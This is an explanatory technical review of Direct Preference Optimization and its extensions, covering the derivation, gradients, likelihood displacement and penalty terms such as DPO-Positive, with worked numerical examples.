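# Extensions of Direct Preference Optimization: reference-model penalties, ternary rankings and relative preference weighting

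## How Direct Preference Optimization learns from pairs of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. DPO is used in the last stage of building a chat model, after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The older method for this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that applying a single classification loss directly to the pairs aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

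Researchers have since proposed many modifications, which often change one of three things: how training keeps the model close to its starting point, what a label can express besides a win, or which answers the loss contrasts and how it weights them. The original derivation helps explain the reasons for these changes.

### Preference training and the labelled pair

Pre-training teaches a model to reproduce both the good and the bad text in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Supervised fine-tuning helps, but it requires someone to write good answers, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write one.

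A labelled pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l for "winning" and "losing"). In one comparison from Rafailov and colleagues' paper, two models summarised a Reddit post by a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend and cannot sleep. Both summaries mention the proposal and ask how to relax, but one adds that he would like to sleep tonight and the night before. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the more concise summary. This comparison comes from the paper's evaluation, but a training pair has the same structure, with the post as x, the concise summary as y_w and the other summary as y_l. A training pair does not include the judge's reasons or any measure of how close the decision was.

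The judge can be a model instead of a person, so "human preference" is often a loose description of what these methods learn. In the 2023 experiments, people labelled the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, but a sentiment classifier did so for a third task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in most popular preference datasets, a strong model now rates the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

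### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the objective of RLHF. Suppose that a function r(x, y) scores every answer y to every prompt x. Write π_θ for the policy, meaning the language model in training, and π_ref for the reference model, the frozen model from which training starts. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself generates. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the policy moves away. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Without this term the policy could drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on, where its scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

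Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Now define the partition function

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

a sum over every possible answer to x. Its job is normalisation: dividing π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) by Z(x) gives probabilities that add up to one. Call the resulting distribution π_r. For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is then KL(π_θ ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

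π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for A and about 7.39 for B, so Z(x) is about 2.28 and the best policy raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.65. With β = 1, the factor for B is only 1.22, and the best policy raises B's probability to 0.23.

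With real text nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every string the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the toy case with β = 0.1, the first term is about 0.118 for B and −0.082 for A, and β log Z(x) is 0.082 for both. Adding the two terms gives 0.2 for B and 0 for A, which are the original rewards.

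The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects rewards to labels. It takes the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 to be σ(r1 − r2), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so the term β log Z(x), the only one that could not be computed, cancels in the subtraction.

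Write h(y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. The difference in implicit reward between the two answers is the margin,

d = β[h(y_w) − h(y_l)].

The model's predicted probability that y_w wins is σ(d), and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(d).

Training averages this over the dataset. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the quantity β h(y), which serves as the reward although no separate network computes it. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function can be written as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so this form of the reward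 loses no generality.

*f-PO* (2024) points out a flaw in this derivation, which is that the substitution treats the policy in training as if it were already optimal, and early in training it is not. The loss is still valid, because any policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward (for which Z(x) equals 1), so −log σ(d) is a proper Bradley–Terry loss at every step. The stronger claim, that the policy is optimal for the judges' own reward, does not hold before convergence. Even at convergence, it depends on the quality of the pairs and on how well the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

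### The gradient, with numbers

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

∇L = −β σ(−d) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(−d) is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong answer. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly therefore get large updates, and pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin get almost none. (The appendix of the 2023 paper prints this weight with the two answers swapped. The version in its main text is right, and Lambert's step-by-step algebra agrees with it.)

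The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) without this weight. Asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model produced a few sensible words and then repeated "when" over and over.

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, after some training, h(y_w) = +2 and h(y_l) = −3. The preferred response is now e², or about 7.4, times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time), so in a 200-token answer, a log-ratio of 2 means that each token is only about one per cent more likely on average. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the predicted win probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. The table compares this case with three others, all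 with β = 0.1.

| Situation | h(y_w) | h(y_l) | Margin d | Win probability | Loss | Weight σ(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both down | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

### What the reference model and β do

The reference model enters the loss as two fixed numbers per pair, log π_ref(y_w|x) and log π_ref(y_l|x). A training program can compute them once and store them, which by Lambert's account halves peak memory use. In the gradient, these numbers affect only the weight σ(−d). The update for any single pair always pushes the margin up, and the reference model determines how soon that push weakens. The loss contains no KL divergence and no other term that pulls the policy back toward the reference model.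 DPO evaluates log-ratios only on the two stored answers, whereas RLHF applies the KL term to answers that the policy generates during training.

The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, ideally the same one that generated the pairs. When that model was unavailable, as with the Anthropic dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the preferred responses and used it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch with the data.

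In the standard reading, a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model and a large β keeps it close. The loss supports this up to a point. Predicting a win with 90 per cent probability requires a margin of about 2.2, which means a log-ratio difference of 22 at β = 0.1 but 4.4 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) still describes 0.1 as the standard default.

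But β also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training d = 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio difference has size β/2, and a very small β means very small steps. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with plain gradient descent, a fixed learning rate and values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and peaked at 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at very small β the policy barely changed. Kruzhilov's explanation is that training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance, and with a small enough β the gradient is below that tolerance from the first step.

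Lambert writes that in DPO β sets the KL distance explicitly. That describes the optimum of the objective, and Kruzhilov's runs show how far a finite training run can be from it. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale each step and partly hide the effect, and the values of β in the sweep are far below 0.1. Comparisons between methods still need care, because changing β at a fixed learning rate changes both the optimum and the gradient scale, and loss values from runs with different β are not comparable.

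### Early results and current use

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The film-review task tested the derivation most directly, because the sentiment classifier was the true reward and the trade-off between reward and KL divergence could be measured. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm then standard in RLHF, at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier's scores. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. Human raters comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. These leads are modest and the models were small, but DPO needed almost no tuning and much less computation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts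 two models in memory for DPO against four for RLHF.

The same survey rates DPO as weak on prompts unlike its training data and sensitive to noisy labels. In the 2023 paper, however, DPO had a higher win rate than PPO, 36 per cent against 26, when summarisers trained on Reddit were tested on news articles. This was a single transfer test, which the paper describes as initial evidence.

DPO is still in routine use. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) follows a published recipe of supervised fine-tuning and then DPO from Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models. *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describe a stage of online DPO, which samples new answers from the current policy instead of using a fixed set of pairs. DPO is also used outside text. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviews ten technical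 reports on image generation and finds that DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, has become the standard final training stage.

### Three assumptions that later methods relax

*The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.* Adding the same amount to h(y_w) and h(y_l) leaves the loss unchanged, which is why the second and third rows of the table above agree in every column from the margin onwards. Yet the preferred response has become seven times as likely in one row and has fallen to little more than a third of its original probability in the other. Lambert describes the fall in the probabilities of both responses as a core issue with DPO in practice.

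*Every pair has a winner, but the data doesn't record how strongly the judge preferred it.* A judge who finds two answers equally good cannot record a tie. DPO also treats narrow and overwhelming wins alike, because the weight σ(−d) depends on how well the policy currently orders the pair, not on the strength of the judge's preference. With one label per pair, −log σ(d) keeps falling as d grows, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. If a hundred judges labelled the same pair and 62 chose y_w, the best margin would be about 0.5, but preference datasets rarely contain repeated labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) and *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) both use scores to restore the missing information about preference strength.

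Both answers must belong to the same prompt for Z(x) to cancel. For answers to two different prompts x1 and x2, the difference in reward contains the leftover term β log Z(x1) − β log Z(x2), which nobody can compute. DPO therefore cannot contrast a good answer to one question with a bad answer to a closely related one. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) makes such contrasts anyway and weights them.

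### Acronyms with more than one meaning

Some abbreviations in the literature on these extensions refer to more than one method, sometimes to methods with little in common. RPO can mean Relative Preference Optimization, Reward-aware Preference Optimization, or the regularized method in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). DPOP already stood for DPO-Positive when Sun (2026) used it for a different penalty in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*. ODPO is the offset method's own abbreviation, but *Ministral 3* and the Phoenix-VL report use it for online DPO, which goes back to *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024).

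| Acronym | Full name | Change to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Relative Preference Optimization | Contrasts answers to different but related prompts |
| RPO | Reward-aware Preference Optimization | Fits the margin to a score gap from a reward model |
| RPO | Regularized Preference Optimization | Adds a supervised fine-tuning loss |
| DPOP | DPO-Positive | Penalises a preferred response that falls below its reference probability |
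| DPOP | DPO with Penalization | Penalises the reference model's own most likely answer when the policy still favours the rejected response |
| ODPO | DPO with an offset | Requires a larger margin for a stronger preference |
| ODPO | Online DPO | Collects new pairs from the current policy during training |

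## Why training can make the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so the earlier example with log-ratios of +2 and −3 (at β = 0.1) has the same loss as a pair at −4 and −9. At −4, the preferred response is less than 2 per cent as likely as it was under the reference model.

The missing probability has to go somewhere, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one. The table works this through for a toy case in which the reference model gives each answer in the pair a probability of 0.10. (Real answers of any length have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

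| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Log-ratios +2 and −3 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Log-ratios −4 and −9 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.47 |

The loss does not depend on the probabilities of answers outside the pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all the labelled answers to a prompt by the same factor and spreading the remaining probability over the other answers in any way. In the table, the factor is about 1/400.

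Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They say it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

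### Measurements of the fall

In several experiments, the probability of the preferred response rises briefly and then falls. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, saw this in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, while the probability of the rejected responses fell throughout. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a Qwen model of the same size on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and the probabilities of both responses fell. This was a single run of 100 passes over the data, so it is better evidence of the loss's eventual effect than of what happens in an ordinary run.

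*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports a similar fall on programming tasks. The average log-probability over 500 examples fell during DPO for every type of response tracked, even when supervised fine-tuning came first.

Whether training has made the preferred responses less likely depends on the starting point of the comparison. In a vision-language model, *ACPO* (2026) found that the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement. But a positive implicit reward means that the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so no displacement had occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition.

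The fall can also be very uneven within an answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens. If one token's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.001, that lowers the log-ratio of the whole answer by 6.2, enough to turn +2 into about −4.

### The pull on the rejected response

Cho and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. Its slope is proportional to 1/π_θ(y_w|x) with respect to the preferred response's probability and 1/π_θ(y_l|x) with respect to the rejected response's. When the preferred response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the slope is four times as steep on the rejected side. If the rejected response falls to 0.001 while the preferred one stays at 0.4, it is 400 times as steep. The loss also approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, for any positive probability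 of the preferred response.

They illustrated the consequence with a small, randomly initialised network, using four prompts with four possible answers each. They labelled one pair of answers per prompt. DPO mainly lowered the probability of the rejected answer and did not suppress some of the unlabelled answers, most visibly on two of the prompts.

I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶

 training adjusts the network's weights, and the probabilities change only as a result. Measured against log-probabilities, the two pushes are equally strong, as *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) points out. If every answer had its own freely adjustable score, a small DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score by some amount a and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount. The preferred answer's log-probability would then change by a(1 − π_w + π_l), where π_w and π_l are the two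 probabilities, and this is never negative. So the steep slope can't make the preferred response fall on its own. For that, the answers have to share weights.

Training against an unlikely answer has a further side effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A gradient step against one token lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, a step of size 2 against the last one changes their scores by +1.4, +0.5 and −1.9. The probabilities become 0.87, 0.13 and 0.002, so the middle token loses about half its probability even though the step was not against it.

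If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the push on the preferred token cancels this effect. In longer answers, the cancellation is no longer exact because the pushes on the preferred and rejected answers act on different contexts once the texts diverge. In experiments on the squeezing effect, probability concentrated on the model's own most likely response, while preferred and unseen responses became less likely.

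### Answers that resemble each other

Jian and colleagues give the condition for a fall in a single small step. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. The preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l,

so it falls when the inner product of the two gradients is larger than the squared length of g_w. Suppose that g_l is 1.5 times as long as g_w and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. In units of ‖g_w‖², the preferred response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both fall, and the margin still grows. If the gradients had the same length, the preferred response could not fall at all. In Jian and colleagues' Qwen run, this quantity started positive and turned negative, in line with the rise and fall of the preferred response. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based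 Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives a similar condition for margin-based losses in general and calls the problem gradient entanglement. It can also work the other way and raise both responses.

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and two one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred words before running DPO on that prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

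| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; Yeah, yes |

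These runs show that several causes proposed earlier, including long answers and interference between many examples, are not necessary. Another explanation, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarises from later work by Rafailov and others, starts from supervised fine-tuning. If the preferred responses look like samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence and cannot be positive, so any change in the policy lowers it. This may well contribute when fine-tuning has used the preferred responses, but Razin and colleagues found similar falls in base models without supervised fine-tuning.

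Their own explanation is geometric. The model's last layer stores a vector for each token and scores the token by the inner product of that vector with a hidden state, which encodes the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors, which raises the scores of other tokens whose vectors point the same way.

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let No = (1, 1), Never = (2, 0) and Yes = (−1, 1), where the first coordinate represents negation. The difference No − Never is (−1, 1), which points away from negation. Moving the hidden state by half of this difference leaves the score of No unchanged, lowers that of Never by 1 and raises that of Yes by 1. If No, Never and Yes start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, this changes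 them to 0.41, 0.03 and 0.56.

For longer answers, let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden states over all token positions in the preferred and rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher CHES score should mean a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, but with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. Its derivation simplifies by treating hidden states as free parameters and setting a family of mostly positive coefficients to one, so the paper also tests the score by experiment. It ranks the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, takes 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and runs DPO on each subset separately. In every model tested, the subsets with higher CHES scores had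 larger falls. On the lowest-scoring subset, the preferred responses became more likely.

Shared tokens predicted the fall in likelihood much less well than CHES did. Pal and colleagues, who proposed DPO-Positive, had suggested that pairs with few differing tokens cause preferred responses to become less likely. But when Razin and colleagues ranked the same data by edit distance, the preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset. UltraFeedback may contain too few near-copies to test the idea properly. Pairs with a high CHES score often have a longer rejected response, so the CHES test doesn't fully separate similarity from length.

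### Spillover between examples

Kim and colleagues studied how training on one pair affects the others. For each of 64 prompts they collected four answers: a preferred and a rejected response from GPT-4o, a light paraphrase of the preferred one, and an answer unlike either. They first took one gradient step on a single pair, starting from the same weights each time. The preferred response and its paraphrase became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the fourth answer's likelihood hardly changed. When they instead took one step on all the pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

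For small steps, the effect of the joint update is roughly the sum of the effects of updating on each pair separately. Training on its own pair makes each preferred response more likely, so the fall in its probability must come from the other pairs. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to similarity in meaning, which is plausible, but they did not measure how one prompt's pair affects another prompt's answers or vary how similar the prompts were. Razin and colleagues' theory allows for spillover even between distinct preferences. It also predicts a fall when the preferred response to one prompt is the rejected response to another.

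For single pairs, Kim and colleagues found that the preferred response became more likely after one training step. Razin and colleagues found that its probability collapsed, but they reported the largest fall over a whole training run. A rise followed by a fall would fit both results.

### When the fall does harm

A request for a short story has many acceptable answers, so making one exact text less likely does little harm if similar texts become more likely. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success at general instruction following as a sign that likelihood displacement is often benign in that setting.

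Moving probability away from the preferred and rejected answers is riskier in mathematics, because few answers are correct and the probability can easily shift to a wrong one. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 responses to "11 × 12 = ?" from the small Qwen model. They used the five most likely correct responses as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely response. DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted response more likely. When that response is wrong, training reinforces an error that isn't in the training data.

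Keeping the preferred response likely does not guarantee better mathematics. Cho and colleagues tested a version of DPO with an added supervised loss, which greatly increased the likelihood of the preferred responses in their small training run. This version scored 26.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 27.5 per cent for plain DPO. Each score comes from a single run, and the difference is small.

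The clearest harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO with the sole aim of making two chat models refuse unsafe requests, which both already did most of the time. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as preferred. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

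Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss did. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score high, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

Sometimes the preferred response should become less likely. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the preferred response in a pair may not be better than what the model already writes. If a strong model trains on pairs of poor answers, raising the probability of the better one can make the model worse. Training against rejected responses may also be useful in itself. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

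### Learning from nearly equal pairs without gradients

Filtering by CHES discards most of the data. Other remedies keep the pairs and change either the loss, as DPO-Positive does, or the divergence behind it, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) does. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove the difficult pairs from the DPO loss and learn from them with ComPO, a zeroth-order method, which compares versions of the model instead of computing gradients.

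They call a pair noisy if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers differ by at most 3, whether or not the label is correct. They train with DPO on the remaining pairs and then use ComPO on the noisy ones:

1. Make 1,600 or 1,800 small random changes to the output layer, each from the same starting weights.
2. Count a change as a success only if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely.
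3. Add up the random changes, with a plus sign for successes and a minus sign for failures. Rescale the sum and set its small entries to zero.
4. Move the weights in that direction, further if more changes succeeded. Skip the update if 20 per cent or fewer did.

The DPO loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the margin between them widens, but here that counts as a failure. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred answer's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected answer's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. The preferred answer's log-probability did not fall in any reported trial, though the trials covered only one preference pair for each of two models.

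The paper's convergence proof offers little reassurance about real models because it assumes a hidden objective that improves exactly when a change passes the test in step 2. Suppose policy B raises the preferred log-probability by 1 and the rejected one by 2, while policy C raises them by 2 and 1. The starting policy and B fail the test against each other, as do the starting policy and C, so the objective must have the same value for all three. But C passes against B, so the objective must also be higher for C than for B, which is a contradiction.

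The benchmark results are modestly encouraging. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6 per cent with DPO, 32.9 with DPO on the clean pairs alone and 35.8 after ComPO, which used only 100 noisy pairs. In the main results, Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 24.1 with DPO to 26.2 with ComPO, but 26.2 is the best of five runs. The mean was 25.0, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average gain was about one point rather than two.

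The same Mistral model did worse on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, where its win rate was 10.5 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent with DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that its shorter answers put it at a disadvantage because the benchmark does not correct for length. They also acknowledge that the log-probability gap is an imperfect way to find ambiguous pairs, since two answers with opposite meanings can be equally likely. CHES might separate the pairs more accurately.

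## Penalty terms added to the loss

DPO-Positive raises the loss whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[h(y_w) − h(y_l) − λ max(0, −h(y_w))]),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. While h(y_w) is zero or positive, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. When h(y_w) is negative, the last term subtracts λ times the size of the fall from the log-ratio difference.

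With β = 0.1, DPO gives a loss of 0.47 when the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers are +2 and −3, and the same loss when they are −4 and −9. Adding the penalty with λ = 5, the value that Cho and colleagues took from the method's original paper, leaves the loss at 0.47 in the first case. In the second, the penalty is 5 × 4 = 20, so the term multiplied by β drops from 5 to −15, the margin drops from 0.5 to −1.5, and the loss rises to 1.70. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, so it would have been far lower if neither answer's probability had changed.

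### How the penalty changes the update

While the penalty is active, the bracket equals (1 + λ)h(y_w) − h(y_l), and the gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−d′)[(1 + λ)∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)],

where d′ is the margin after the penalty. With λ = 5, the preferred response's gradient counts six times. The penalty also makes the pair look badly ordered, which raises the weight σ(−d′) from 0.38 to 0.82 in the example. Together the two effects make the push on the preferred response 13 times as strong as under DPO. The push against the rejected response roughly doubles.

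An active penalty makes a single small step much less likely to lower the preferred response's log-probability, which now changes in proportion to (1 + λ)‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l. In the earlier example of two similar answers, where g_l was 1.5 times as long as g_w and the cosine between them was 0.8, DPO changed the preferred response's log-probability by −0.2. With λ = 5 and the penalty active, the change is 6 − 1.2 = +4.8. But the rejected response's log-probability also rises, by 6 × 1.2 − 2.25 = +4.95, so the gap between the two narrows slightly. For similar answers, an active penalty therefore mainly restores the probability of both. Once the preferred response is back at its reference probability, the penalty switches off and ordinary DPO resumes.

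The preferred response's probability may therefore stay close to its reference value. Cho and colleagues saw something similar in a small network with four prompts. DPO-Positive kept the preferred answers' probabilities from falling but hardly raised them, and on one prompt the probability barely changed.

The penalty also doesn't prevent the preferred response from falling below its reference probability, because the loss is still below its starting value whenever h(y_l) is less than (1 + λ)h(y_w). If the preferred response has fallen to −4, the rejected one has to be below −24, and at −29 the loss is back at 0.47. DPO-Positive penalizes the preferred response only for drops below the reference model. The rejected response can fall without limit, and the loss still doesn't include answers outside the pair.

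The strength λ needs tuning, and papers don't agree on what it multiplies. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, restate the method with β multiplying the penalty, as above. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, print it with the penalty outside β:

L = −log σ(β[h(y_w) − h(y_l)] − λ max(0, −h(y_w))).

In the running example, this version gives a loss of 19.5 instead of 1.70. Using λ in this formula is equivalent to using λ/β in the other one. Ociepa and colleagues used β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5, which multiplies the preferred response's gradient by 51 under this formula and by 3.5 under the other. A λ value taken from a paper therefore has the intended effect only with that paper's formula.

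Bielik is a Polish language model with 11 billion parameters. Ociepa and colleagues tried DPO, PPO and three other preference methods before choosing DPO-Positive. They trained the model on about 72,000 pairs, after discarding any pair whose scores differed by less than two points on a ten-point scale. Their main aim was a consistent style of answer. They give no scores for the alternatives when explaining their choice, so Bielik is evidence that DPO-Positive works in a released model, but we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

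### Adding a supervised term

A simpler remedy is to keep imitating the preferred response during preference training:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x).

The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, often called the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. The same idea appears in SLiC-HF, a method about as old as DPO. The SLiC-HF formula in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* requires the preferred response's log-probability to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed amount δ, and adds a supervised term on a good answer taken from either the fine-tuning data or the model's own top-ranked candidates.

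Large developers adopted the combination in 2024. Pang, Zhu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 report for it, and Cho and colleagues cite Nvidia's Nemotron-4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a setting that adds the two losses, each with a weight of 1, in TRL, a widely used training library. But *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the plain DPO loss as its objective for more than 200,000 pairs.

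*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* illustrates the purpose of the supervised term with three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only label prefers *a* to *b*. DPO ignores answers outside the pair, so a policy that gives *a* and *c* a probability of 0.5 each minimises the DPO loss, even though it would give the worst answer half the time. The supervised term is smallest when π(*a*) = 1, so adding it to the loss favours the policy that always gives *a*.

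The same paper derives the combined loss, which it calls Regularized Preference Optimization, from a worst-case argument:

1. A fixed dataset says little about the reward of answers unlike those in it. So let an adversary choose the reward function.
2. The adversary minimises a sum of two quantities: how badly the reward function fits the labels, and η times the policy's expected reward relative to a baseline policy, less the usual KL term.
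3. Choose the policy that does best against this adversary. A high reward for an unfamiliar answer is of no use to it unless the labels support that reward.
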